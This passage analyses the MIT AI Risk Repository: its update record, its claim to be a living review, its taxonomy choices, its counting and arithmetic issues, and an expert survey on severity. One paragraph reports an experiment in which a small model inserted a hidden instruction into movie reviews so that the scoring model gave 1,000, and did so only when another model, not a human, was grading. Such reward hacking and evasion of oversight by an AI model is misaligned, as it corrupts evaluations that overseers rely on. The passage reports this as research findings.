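The 2025 report may also introduce circularity. Both the report and its 2026 successor cite the MIT AI Risk Initiative's work, according to the initiative's *About Us*. If authors consult the repository when compiling a list of risks, and the team then adds that list to the repository, the new entries are not fully independent evidence that experts are concerned about those risks. The problem will probably grow as more authors use the repository.

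Five of the 22 documents added in versions 2 and 3 explicitly defined "risk", compared with only three of the original 43. All five definitions combine the likelihood of a harm with its severity.

**Version 4**, released on December 4, 2025, included two documents based on real events. Li and colleagues (2025) analyzed 499 publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. At MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, Stanley and Lettie (2024) studied 135 incidents involving chatbots and similar systems. Such lists can include only harms that somebody noticed and reported, but they are a useful check on lists based on theory.

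Other additions covered kinds of AI that had received little attention in the repository. *Embodied AI* (2025), by Perlo and colleagues, is about robots and similar machines. *Risks of AI Scientists* (2024), by Tang and colleagues, is about AI agents that can run experiments on their own. It classifies the risks by the user's intent, the scientific field and what the agent's work might damage, such as human health or the natural environment.

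In *New Updates to the MIT AI Risk Repository*, McCarron and two colleagues at the law firm Burges Salmon summarized the update for the firm's clients. They highlighted a finding that generative AI can put people who never use it at greater risk than its users. They also highlighted a paper by Ze Shen Chin on six catastrophic risks. Chin argues that four of them are outside the control of the companies that develop the models. If Chin is right, a regulator who examines only how developers build their models will miss much of the danger.

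Chin's paper also shows how much detail can be lost when the team fits a source into the repository. Chin describes each risk by seven attributes, including how far its effects reach and whether they follow directly from the cause. The Causal Taxonomy has columns for only two of the seven, entity and intent.

Of the nine documents added in Version 4, four date from 2025, four from 2024 and one from 2023. The oldest, a UK government paper written for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, took about two years to reach the repository. By the April 2025 update, the team had either not heard of the five older documents or not finished processing them.

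### Why the announced additions exceed the total

The rounded numbers in the announcements add up to about 1,870 entries, 145 more than the actual total of 1,725. The MIT AI Risk Initiative doesn't explain the difference, but the exact totals in the paper show where most of it comes from.

The database grew by 835 entries between versions 1 and 3. The announced additions, about 300 in version 2 and about 600 in version 3, total 900, but rounding could explain the difference of 65. For example, additions of 280 and 555 would total 835 and round to 300 and 600.

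Version 4 reportedly added nearly 200 entries, but the total rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. Rounding is unlikely to account for a gap that large. The team may have removed or merged some older entries, counted the new entries before discarding some of them, or made a loose estimate. A list of deleted and changed entries would show which explanation is right.

The paper contains another sign that the team did not fully update its figures for version 4. In version 3, the counts added up to the total of 1,612 entries: 1,390 had causal codes, 135 were too vague to code and 87 did not fit the definition of a risk. In version 4, the number with codes rose by 90, but the number of vague entries rose by only one and the number that did not fit stayed the same, which leaves the 22 uncoded entries unexplained. The team most likely carried forward the old breakdown of reasons without recounting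 the entries.

The December announcement also describes the database as having "over 1,700 coded risks". The database has that many entries, but only about 1,500 of them have codes from either taxonomy. The paper's exact totals are the safest figures for measuring growth, and they are available for every version except the second.

### Nine new documents or 22?

Reports differ on how many frameworks the team added in April 2025. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository* gives the number as 22, while CISO Platform's *MIT* (2025), a post on a site for information security managers, gives it as nine.

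The website lists nine new documents for April 2025, while the paper revised that month reports 22. Both numbers are correct, because the paper's total covers everything added since the first version, including 13 documents from December 2024. Someone who combined the two accounts could count those 13 twice.

Burges Salmon also describes the 1,612 entries as "unique", although many of them describe the same risk.

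### Promised and actual updates

On December 31, 2024, the MIT AI Risk Initiative announced plans to release an update in each quarter of 2025, with new frameworks and any resulting changes to the definitions of risks. It released two updates that year, in April and December.

The team had also set a "stretch goal" for 2025 of a major update that might add or remove categories. Adding a subdomain on multi-agent risks partly met this goal, but the team removed no subdomains and kept the same seven domains.

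In their 2026 paper, Slattery and colleagues describe a cycle of two updates a year. This is more realistic, since it matches what the team managed in 2025. But an update on that schedule would have been due around June 2026, and there is no sign of one. The repository's main page still gave the version 4 figures that month, and in August 2026 the MIT AI Risk Initiative's guide for AI assistants still listed December 2025 as the date of the latest update.

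In April 2026 the team released the AI Risk Navigator, the search tool that covers all its datasets, and Michaels and colleagues invited comments on it until June. Also in April, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) publicized an "April 2026 Update". CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) explains that this update concerns a separate collection of more than 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents, not the repository.

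The initiative now also tracks AI incidents, reviews how companies respond to risks, classifies safety measures and surveys experts about emerging dangers. It listed eight core team members in November 2026. With so many projects for a small team, delays in updating the original database are unsurprising. The database contains nothing published in 2026, so users won't find that year's *International AI Safety Report* in it.

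Parts of the website are further behind than the database. In mid-November 2026, nearly a year after version 4, the MIT AI Risk Initiative page about the project still described a database of "more than 1,600 risks from more than 65 frameworks". The database had 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, so the description was literally true, but a reader would take the figures to be current. The announcement of version 4 also gives the previous version's totals at the bottom of the page.

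### Is the repository a living review?

The word "living" has a fairly exact meaning in medicine. In *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014), Julian Elliott and colleagues proposed online summaries that researchers would update as new studies appeared. They did so because ordinary reviews went out of date too quickly to be reliable guides to treatment.

Cochrane, an international organization that produces reviews of health research, later turned the idea into detailed rules. Under its guidance (Cochrane, 2019), a review team must search the main databases every month while the review is living, decide in advance when new evidence will lead to an update, and keep readers informed of evidence it has found but not yet included.

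Five years later, Akl, Khabsa and colleagues (2024) published a reporting standard, *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*. They ask review authors to publish their search schedule, describe what changed between versions and state any plan for ending the updates, or say that they have none.

It is fair to compare the repository with these rules because Slattery and colleagues write that they aim to maintain "a living review of AI risks" and cite a 2017 paper by Elliott and colleagues from which Cochrane took its definition. The table compares the main requirements with the team's practice.

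| Standard for a living review | The repository |
|---|---|
| Search the main databases every month | One search, in April 2024 |
| Fix the rules for updating in advance | Quarterly updates pledged for 2025 and two made, then a biannual cycle |
| Describe the changes in each version | Announcements list the new documents, but give only rounded numbers of entries |
| Tell readers about evidence not yet included | The spreadsheet has lists of documents accepted, refused and under consideration |
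| State any plan for ending the updates | The team has promised to label the repository an archive if upkeep stops |

The repository clearly fails the first requirement and partly meets the others. Cochrane distinguishes a living review from one that is often updated, and the difference is largely whether researchers keep searching and commit to a schedule. By that standard, the repository is closer to an often-updated review.

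The repository should not be judged too harshly for a delay of a few months, which does less damage than it would in a medical review. A new drug trial can reverse a review's conclusion, and doctors who rely on the old version may harm patients. A new list of AI risks usually repeats many that the repository already contains. Monthly searches also take a lot of work. Cochrane advises teams to have a search specialist and at least two people available to screen the results every month.

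Some medical projects have chosen to search every six months, which is a more reasonable comparison. *A Living Database of HIV Implementation Research (LIVE Project)* sets out the plan for a collection of reviews on how to deliver HIV care. The team committed to running a full search every six months and, if it found nothing new, recording the date and saying so, which would let readers know whether an unchanged review was up to date or neglected. The MIT team could give its users the same information by putting the date of its last search on the repository's main page.

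*Efficacy, safety and policy implications of anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies for Alzheimer's disease*, the plan for a living review of these drugs, also sets a six-month interval between updates, with earlier updates if regulators approve an important drug or researchers publish a major trial. The repository could use a similar rule and add each new *International AI Safety Report* soon after it appears.

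Many medical reviews labeled "living" also fall short of the standard. Cochrane teams published 25 living reviews on COVID-19. By June 2023 they had never updated 13 of these and had updated eight only once, according to *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews*. Only two had received three or more updates, so the repository, with three, would have ranked near the top of the group. The comparison slightly favors the repository, because some of the reviews were less than a year old and had had little time to change.

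The repository is less well maintained than the Cochrane review described in *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024). The Cochrane team had searched for new studies 30 times and published three full updates. The MIT and Queensland team has also published three updates but has reported no new searches.

### What a new search could find

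The original 43 documents and the 31 accepted suggestions account for all 74 documents in the repository, so later searches added none.

Suggestions work well for finding documents that many people in the field already know, but they can miss more obscure ones. Suppose two researchers at a small Brazilian university publish a good general taxonomy of AI risks, but they have never met anyone from the team and none of their readers thinks to fill in the form. A database search would find the paper if its abstract contained ordinary words such as "AI", "framework" and "risk". Without that search, the paper may never be added to the repository.

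A new search would take less work than the first. The team would need to look only at records from after April 4, 2024, and it could train its ranking software on the thousands of records it labeled relevant or irrelevant that year. It could also search older records for terms that the first search lacked.

A search every year or two would show how much the present method misses, although even a partial search would return many irrelevant results because the number of papers on AI has grown quickly. The team could reasonably continue to rely on experts if it found only a few eligible documents that nobody had suggested, but if it found 20, users would know that the collection had a serious gap.

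### If the updates stop

The COVID-19 reviews show why the team's promise to label an abandoned repository as an archive is useful. In June 2023, Cochrane Library readers could still identify 20 of the 25 as living, although the authors had never updated about half of the original group. Only about a quarter of the reviews gave criteria for ending their living status.

The promise sets no limit on how long the team can go without an update before changing the label. Projects like this rarely end with a decision. People move to other work, and the next version slips by a few months. A fixed rule would help, such as changing the label if 18 months pass without an update or a new search.

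The data would survive even if the team disbanded, because the license allows others to continue the work. A successor could use the written definitions to code new documents in roughly the same way, but would still need money, staff and enough standing in the field for experts to keep sending suggestions.

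## When does a new kind of risk get its own category?

The MIT and Queensland team has added only one subdomain since the repository opened, 7.6 Multi-agent risks. It was added in the April 2025 update and covers harm that AI systems cause through their interactions. Other new subjects, such as harm to animals, went into existing subdomains. Slattery and colleagues give no rule for when a subject needs a new category, but these cases suggest how the team decides.

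### What the older categories could not hold

Suppose two rival gas stations let AI programs set their prices. Each program learns that whenever it cuts its price, the other does too, so both keep prices high. The owners never discussed prices, and each program is earning a profit as intended, but drivers pay more.

None of the 23 original subdomains suits this case. It isn't fraud, because nobody planned it. Lack of capability doesn't fit, since both programs work well. The closest match is probably 7.1, on AI that pursues its own goals, because the definition includes conflict with ethical standards. But these programs are serving their owners' goals, and few users would look there for a case about gas prices.

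The new subdomain draws on *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report by more than 40 authors for the Cooperative AI Foundation. It gives three reasons why it is not enough to make each AI agent (a system that acts with some independence toward a goal) safe by itself. Two agents that faithfully serve different people can conflict if those people's interests differ. Errors that are tolerable in one system can build up as they pass through many. A group of agents can also develop abilities or goals that none of its members has. A company that tests its system in isolation could miss all these problems.

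### How groups of agents fail

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures into three kinds:

- **Miscoordination:** agents share a goal but pursue it in incompatible ways.
- **Conflict:** agents have different goals and reach an outcome that is worse than necessary, meaning that at least one could have done better without making another worse off. This covers overfishing as well as war.
- **Collusion:** agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as at the gas stations.

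They illustrate conflict with a 2024 test by Piatti and colleagues, in which groups of language models shared resources such as the fish in a lake. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of cases.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because agents with harmful incentives could become better at acting on them.

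They also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Some examples in the table are adapted from their cases, and the others are illustrations.

| Risk factor | How it can cause harm | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Agents know different things and may hide them | Two bargaining agents conceal their limits and miss a deal that would have suited both |
| Network effects | A small change affects the whole group | An error spreads as AI news services rewrite each other's stories |
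| Selection pressures | Training or competition favors bad behavior | Customers choose the most ruthless bargaining agent, so developers build more like it |
| Destabilizing dynamics | Agents react to each other in unpredictable loops | Trading programs drive share prices down within minutes, as in the 2010 Flash Crash |
| Commitment and trust | Agents cannot make believable promises, or make threats they cannot withdraw | An automated weapons system retaliates after a false alarm |
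| Emergent agency | A group acquires goals or abilities that no member has | A user divides a harmful task among several models, and each part looks harmless |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents create new openings for attackers | A malicious instruction spreads from one agent to the next |

The evidence for these dangers is mixed. Three of the report's 13 case studies are historical, including one on pricing algorithms in the German gasoline market. Seven come from earlier research, and the other three are small experiments that Hammond and colleagues ran themselves.

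### The ambulance experiment

One of these experiments tested miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. A third model, GPT-4 Vision, wrote descriptions of simulated scenes in which an ambulance approached from behind on a two-lane road. Each driving model used the description to choose an action, such as moving to the right lane. A run counted as a failure if the two choices blocked the ambulance.

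The pair failed in 31 of 40 runs (77.5%), while GPT-3.5 models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40 (5%). The difference is far too large to be luck, and it shows how two systems can fail together when each follows a sensible rule.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about real traffic. The researchers gave the models opposite rules, so frequent failures were to be expected. Cars trained for India and the United States would also rarely share a road. The models chose from written descriptions and did not have to steer or interpret sensor data. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that this simple experiment may not reflect real conditions. Also testing two models trained on the same country's rules would have helped show whether the training had simply made them worse at the task.

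Slattery and colleagues repeat the 77.5% figure in their description of the new subdomain. They leave out the 5% for ordinary models and call the systems "driving models", so a reader could easily mistake them for self-driving cars on a real road.

### A subdomain built mainly on one report

The team's long description of 7.6 follows Hammond and colleagues closely, with the same three failures and seven factors. The short definition on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website names conflict and collusion but omits miscoordination. Someone who reads only that version might not realize that the ambulance case belongs in 7.6.

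Most of the entries in subdomain 7.6 probably come from the report by Hammond and colleagues. The subdomain holds about 3% of the entries that have a domain, or roughly 45. Hammond and colleagues list 33 specific risks under ten headings, which would make 43 entries if the team copied every risk and heading. The other four source documents with entries in 7.6 would then supply only a few between them.

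All the coded entries from the report are in subdomain 7.6, although some resemble risks in other subdomains. For example, "social engineering at scale" is close to fraud. This choice is defensible because Hammond and colleagues excluded any risk that a single AI system could pose in essentially the same way.

Another of their experiments is harder to classify. They trained a small language model on 120 texts that mentioned how such models can be manipulated, then asked it to write movie reviews for another model to score from 0 to 10. About 4% of the time, it inserted an instruction that made the scoring model award 1,000. It never did this when told a human would score the reviews. The trick requires a second model, so it fits subdomain 7.6, but it is also an attack on an AI system (2.2) and a form of reward hacking (7.1). A user interested in AI systems that supervise each other would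 need to search all three subdomains.

### Harm to animals

Slattery and colleagues list Coghlan and Parker's framework of harms to animals under only one subdomain, environmental harm. Neither the subdomain's short definition nor its longer description mentions animals.

Some of the harms in Coghlan and Parker's framework reasonably fit under environmental harm. The framework includes unintentional harms, both direct and indirect, and a data center that drains a wetland would hurt the animals that live there. But an AI system that helps a farm keep more hens in each shed would harm the hens whatever its effect on the environment. The farm might even use less electricity per egg while the hens live in worse conditions.

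The causal codes for intent keep some of the framework's detail, but the Domain Taxonomy has no filter that separates harm to hens from carbon emissions. A user therefore has to search the descriptions for "animal" or the name of a species.

A missing category can also affect decisions outside the database. Slattery and colleagues recommend that organizations use the 24 subdomains as a checklist when they review a product's design. The checklist would remind a company that makes software for chicken farms to consider its electricity use, but not how the software affects the hens.

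### AI welfare

AI welfare has its own subdomain even though only two source documents have entries in it. One is a 2016 literature review by Meek and colleagues, and the other is the 2025 paper led by Risto Uuk, a co-author of the repository. Only the first was among the original 43 documents, so the subdomain began with a single source. It probably still has only three entries, since the percentages that Slattery and colleagues report for its causal codes are all multiples of one third. Coghlan and Parker's framework has five kinds of harm, so it may well have supplied more entries than this subdomain has in total.

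In their notes on the taxonomy's development, Slattery and colleagues call AI welfare a "minor theme" that was missing from their draft. They argue that the subject deserves attention until people can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. This is a good reason to keep a small category, since users might otherwise overlook the question.

The same argument supports a category for animals at least as strongly, since there is much less doubt that hens can suffer. Slattery and colleagues use animals to explain AI welfare, saying that sentient systems may deserve some of the rights that many animals now have. The best defense of giving AI welfare a category but not animals is practical, because the coders could put harm to animals under the environment, however awkwardly, while no other subdomain covered the suffering of an AI system.

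### Is there a rule?

Slattery and colleagues criticize other taxonomies because few have an explicit revision process. They describe in detail their own three rounds of revision before launch, but that account ends with 23 subdomains. They do not explain how or when they decided to add the 24th.

Their method implies that the taxonomy should change when some entries do not fit it. This rule is consistent with the team's treatment of AI welfare, multi-agent risks and robots. The team sorted the entries from Perlo and colleagues' paper on embodied AI into nine existing subdomains, which span all seven domains. A robot may be a new kind of machine, but the taxonomy already covers the privacy problem it raises by filming the inside of a home and the employment problem it raises by replacing a warehouse worker.

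AI welfare got its own category on the basis of one document, so the number of documents cannot be the test. Poor fit alone does not explain the decisions either, because many harms to animals fit poorly under the environment but did not get a separate category.

Timing may explain the rest. The team added AI welfare while it was still designing the taxonomy, when adding a category took little work. After launch, users who had already sorted their own risks into the 23 subdomains would have to check them again if the team added another. Harm to animals came up after launch in a single paper. Multi-agent risks also came up after launch, but in three documents at once, one of which had dozens of relevant items. The team may therefore change a published taxonomy only when a risk fits it poorly and there is a lot of material on that risk.

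This is a guess based on a few cases, and the team may just have thought multi-agent risks were more important. Slattery and colleagues recommend giving these risks more attention in future frameworks because AI systems are increasingly likely to interact without human involvement.

A written rule would make these decisions easier to check. For example, the team could flag entries that fit their subdomain badly and consider adding a subdomain once 20 flagged entries share a theme. Users could then see which subjects lacked a category and argue for any that the team had neglected.

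### Did the team recode older entries?

Slattery and colleagues do not say whether anyone reviewed the older entries when 7.6 appeared, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative does not mention any recoding in its December 2025 announcement.

Five documents have entries in 7.6. The team added three of them to the repository in April 2025 and the other two, a research agenda by Anwar and colleagues and a framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, in December. None of the 56 earlier documents has an entry there. They may have contained little about groups of AI agents, or the team may have left their entries in their original categories.

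Some older documents did touch on the subject. Hammond and colleagues cite the 2024 study of AI assistants by Iason Gabriel and colleagues for the concern that inequality could grow if some people have stronger agents than others. That study has been in the repository since the start and has entries in 16 subdomains, but none in 7.6. The team may still have done the recoding, because a coder could reasonably have kept such a risk under the unfair distribution of benefits.

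Until the team clarifies this, users can't be sure that filtering for 7.6 finds all the relevant entries from before April 2025. They can look for any missing entries by clearing the filter and searching the descriptions for "agents", "interact" and "collu", which matches both "collude" and "collusion".

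## What do the repository's counts show?

The repository's counts measure how often the source documents mention each kind of risk, not how likely or harmful that risk is. In version 4, risks from AI systems in use appear much more often than risks from systems in development, and risks attributed to people appear almost as often as those attributed to AI.

### Who or what causes the risks

The table gives the causal codes that Slattery and colleagues report for the first and current versions. The percentages are shares of the entries that have causal codes. Version 4 has 1,480 such entries.

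| Factor | Level | Version 1 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | Human | 34% | 38% |
| Entity | AI | 51% | 42% |
| Entity | Other | 15% | 20% |
| Intent | Intentional | 35% | 35% |
| Intent | Unintentional | 37% | 35% |
| Intent | Other | 27% | 30% |
| Timing | Pre-deployment | 10% | 13% |
| Timing | Post-deployment | 65% | 62% |
| Timing | Other | 24% | 25% |

Slattery and colleagues still write that authors attribute "a majority" of the risks to AI systems, although that share is now 42%, the largest but less than half. It was a majority in version 1, so the wording is probably left over from then.

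The most common combination of codes, at 18% of the entries, is a person deliberately causing harm with a deployed system, such as a scammer cloning a voice. An AI system unintentionally causing harm after deployment, such as a chatbot giving the wrong dose for a medicine, accounts for 14%. No other combination reaches 10%.

Intentional and unintentional risks have equal shares overall, but in most subjects one kind is much more common. In the three subdomains on malicious actors, 82% to 89% of entries are intentional, while 78% of those on unfair discrimination are unintentional. The overall balance therefore depends on how many lists of each kind of risk the team collected, and adding a few long lists of scams would make AI risks look more intentional.

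Slattery and colleagues worry about the small share of pre-deployment risks (13%) and suggest that too much attention to finished systems could hide threats from development. They add that the right balance depends on how frequent and severe the risks are, but they did not collect evidence on either. The 13% probably understates how many risks begin in development, because the coders often classified risks by when the harm appears, as they did with unfair discrimination.

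### Why did AI's share fall?

The share of entries that list AI as the cause of a risk fell by nine percentage points between versions 1 and 4. If the team did not change its earlier codes and coded about the same proportion of entries in each version, only about a third of the entries added since version 1 list AI as the cause, while about two fifths list people.

The new documents might simply cover different subjects. One of them, by Marchal and colleagues (2024), has only human-caused, intentional entries. A rough calculation can test how much the choice of subjects matters:

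estimated AI share = sum over all subdomains of (subdomain's share of entries × share of its entries attributed to AI)

Applying version 4's causal codes to version 4's mix of subjects attributes about 45% of risks to AI, and applying them to version 1's mix attributes about 46%. The version 4 figure should be 42%, so the method is imprecise, partly because the published percentages are rounded. Still, the change of subjects seems to explain only about one point of the nine-point fall. Most of the fall must have happened within subdomains, with coders attributing the same kinds of risk to AI less often than before.

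The share of entries coded as unintentional also changed within subdomains. It fell from 87% to 67% for environmental harm and rose from 8% to 22% for inequality and worse jobs.

Recent authors may describe these risks differently, perhaps with more emphasis on decisions by companies and governments. Or the coders' habits may have changed, since one person has usually coded each entry. The team could find out by recoding a sample of the first version's entries without looking at the old codes. Until someone does this, the fall is weak evidence that experts have changed their minds about what causes AI risks.

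### Which subjects appear most often?

In the next table, entry share is the percentage of all entries that fall in a domain, and document share is the percentage of source documents with at least one entry in that domain.

| Domain | Entry share, version 1 | Entry share, version 4 | Document share, version 1 | Document share, version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination & toxicity | 16% | 14% | 71% | 70% |
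| 2. Privacy & security | 14% | 13% | 68% | 67% |
| 3. Misinformation | 7% | 5% | 44% | 47% |
| 4. Malicious actors & misuse | 14% | 16% | 68% | 73% |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | 8% | 7% | 41% | 52% |
| 6. Socioeconomic & environmental harms | 18% | 19% | 73% | 77% |
| 7. AI system safety, failures & limitations | 24% | 26% | 76% | 78% |

The safety domain leads on both measures, partly because the team defined it broadly. It has six subdomains, while misinformation has two.

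A domain's share of documents and its share of entries can move in opposite directions, so whether interest appears to have risen or fallen can depend on the measure used. Human-computer interaction rose from 41% to 52% of documents but fell from 8% to 7% of entries. More authors now mention overreliance or loss of autonomy, but other domains gained entries faster.

The same problem affects subdomains. In version 1, unfair discrimination had 8% of the entries and toxic content had 6%. In version 4, discrimination had 6% and toxic content had 8%. Yet the share of documents that cover each subdomain hardly changed. Discrimination still appears in 63% of documents and toxic content in about a third. The most likely reason is that a few of the new documents divide toxic content into many categories.

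Document share is the better measure of how widely authors recognize a risk. Entry share says more about how finely they divide it.

### Why 1,725 entries are not 1,725 risks

The database keeps repeated risks and counts both categories and subcategories, so a finely divided list adds more entries than a coarse one. Suppose one author lists "bias" as a single risk, and another lists bias by race, sex, age and disability under a general heading. The first adds one entry and the second adds five, though both may be equally worried about bias.

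AIR 2024, the taxonomy by Zeng and colleagues, is probably the most finely divided source, with more than 300 categories. Slattery and colleagues do not say how many entries it supplied, but their tables imply a range of 11 to about 190. Each document has at least one entry for every subdomain it covers, and AIR 2024 covers 11, so it supplied at least 11 entries. By the same reasoning, the other 12 documents in the same update supplied at least 109. The whole update added about 300 entries, which leaves at most about 190 for AIR 2024. Readers can find the exact number by filtering the spreadsheet by source document.

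The team's choice of how many categories to copy affects each domain's share of entries. AIR 2024 has no entries in the safety domain. If the team had copied 200 more of its categories, all outside that domain, the domain's share would have fallen from 26% to about 23%, even if nobody's views on AI safety had changed.

Counting each document only once per subdomain reduces this effect. Version 4 then has 607 mentions instead of 1,506 entries with a domain, or about 2.5 entries per mention. This still does not give the number of different risks, because one subdomain can contain many.

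### Entries per document

Multi-agent risks have 3% of the entries but appear in only 7% of the documents. To convert these percentages, multiply the first by the 1,506 entries with a domain and the second by the 72 documents that supplied entries:

- 0.03 × 1,506 = about 45 entries
- 0.07 × 72 = about 5 documents
- 45 / 5 = about 9 entries per document

The table repeats the calculation for three other subdomains. The published percentages are rounded, so the results are approximate, especially for competitive dynamics.

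| Subdomain | Entry share | Document share | Entries | Documents | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 3% | 7% | 45 | 5 | 9 |
| Toxic content | 8% | 33% | 120 | 24 | 5 |
| Unfair discrimination | 6% | 63% | 90 | 45 | 2 |
| Competitive dynamics | 1% | 21% | 15 | 15 | 1 |

Unfair discrimination has twice as many entries as multi-agent risks, but it appears in nine times as many documents. The average of nine multi-agent entries per document is misleading, because the report by Hammond and colleagues probably supplied most of those entries.

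Competitive dynamics accounts for only 1% of entries, which makes the subject look neglected, but about one document in five mentions it. Authors seem to treat the race between developers as a single risk and see little reason to divide it.

### How much does each document cover?

The median document covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and only 13 of the 72 documents cover more than half. The broadest, by Gipiškis and colleagues (2024), covers 20. Two documents cover only one subdomain: Hammond and colleagues' report on multi-agent risks and Coghlan and Parker's framework of harms to animals.

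Low coverage is not necessarily a fault in a specialized document. Coverage also doesn't measure depth, since a document with one vague sentence on privacy counts the same as one with ten pages on it.

The 31 documents added later are broader than the original ones, covering an average of 9.3 subdomains compared with 7.8. Authors may be writing more complete lists, or the experts who suggest documents may prefer broad ones.

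### Percentages that do not match their fractions

Slattery and colleagues also report how many documents contain each causal code, but several of their percentages don't match the fractions beside them. For example, they report that 65 of 74 documents (85%) contain human-caused risks, but 65/74 is 88%. The table shows a check of all nine figures. Its last column is a count of the marks in the paper's own table of documents.

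| Code | Published fraction | Published percentage | Correct percentage for that fraction | Documents marked in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 65/74 | 85% | 88% | 63 |
| AI | 70/74 | 93% | 95% | 69 |
| Other entity | 58/74 | 77% | 78% | 58 |
| Intentional | 65/74 | 85% | 88% | 63 |
| Unintentional | 64/74 | 85% | 86% | 63 |
| Other intent | 67/74 | 89% | 91% | 66 |
| Pre-deployment | 46/74 | 59% | 62% | 44 |
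| Post-deployment | 69/74 | 92% | 93% | 68 |
| Other timing | 63/74 | 84% | 85% | 63 |

In seven of the nine rows, the published percentage matches the number of marks (for example, 63/74 is 85%), so the mistakes in those rows are in the fractions. In the remaining two rows, "Other entity" and "Other timing", the fraction matches the marks but the percentage is one point too low.

Two documents supplied no entries, so the share could also reasonably be calculated out of 72. Human-caused risks would then appear in 63 of 72 documents, or about 88%.

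The first version of the paper contains a similar error. It gives average coverage as "7 out of 23 (34%)" subdomains, but 7/23 is 30%. The true average was 7.8 (34%), which the team apparently rounded down to 7.

None of these errors is large enough to change a conclusion. But anyone who quotes the figures should recalculate them from the spreadsheet.

### Mentions are not a measure of danger

The database does not record how likely or severe a risk is, as Slattery and colleagues acknowledge. A risk can appear often because it is common, because it is easy to describe, or because authors copy from each other. Some risks, such as multi-agent risks, can appear rarely because they are new.

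Slattery and colleagues sometimes forget this limit when they give advice. They suggest that regulators could address the "37% of risks" attributed to human decisions (38% in their results table) with training requirements, and the 42% attributed to AI with technical standards. These percentages are shares of entries, so they don't show how a regulator should divide its effort. Many of the human-caused entries are also about criminals, whom training requirements would not reach.

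They also write that the repository reveals "safe harbors" for innovation, where risks are well understood and manageable. The data cannot support this claim, because no field in the database records how well anyone understands or can control a risk.

### What 272 experts thought

Several members of the repository team tried to supply the missing severity judgments. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate the 24 subdomains. MIT Sloan announced the results on June 3, 2026, in *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI*, and its news site covered them in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*.

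The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts (79%) completed them all. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance to qualify.

Experts rated the severity of only those risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. For example, an expert might give 30 points to "minor", 60 to "substantial" and 10 to "catastrophic". The researchers then averaged these distributions. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or an equally extreme harm of another kind, such as the global collapse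 of democracy.

The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organizations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, alongside their shares in the repository.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% confidence interval | Entry share | Document share |
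|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 5% | 26% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 1% | 21% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 5% | 60% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 4% | 41% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 3% | 37% |

These five subdomains hold only about 18% of the repository's entries. Competitive dynamics has 1%, yet the experts rated it among the most severe risks. Toxic content and lack of robustness have 8% each, more than any other subdomain, but neither is in the experts' top five. A company that set its priorities by counting entries would therefore have very different priorities from these experts.

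The order within the top five means little, because the averages differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, five remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and weapons, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralization. None of the 24 fell below 5%.

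When all the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most, which could be outside their own field, cyberattacks and weapons came first with 26.8%. Overreliance came 8th on this list but 20th for severity, so the same group ranked risks differently depending on the question.

The experts also judged who is most vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for addressing them, neither of which the repository records. They rated users and affected members of the public as the most vulnerable, but assigned most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable sectors.

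### How far to trust the experts' numbers

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Repository's results page for the study, states that 18 of the risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. This wording makes the experts' opinions sound like measurements. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize what the experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

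The chances for separate risks cannot be combined as if they were independent, because one disaster could fall under several headings. If a company rushed out a model that helped criminals shut down a continent's power grid, an expert could count it under competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and cyberattacks. Treating eighteen risks of 10% each as independent would give an 85% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁸) of at least one catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the overall chance and warn readers not to infer that it is high.

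"Catastrophic" also covers both a $100 billion loss and a million deaths. The paper does not separate the two, so a 20% chance of catastrophe does not mean a 20% chance of mass death. The scale also has no level for a $50 billion loss, because "severe" financial losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion.

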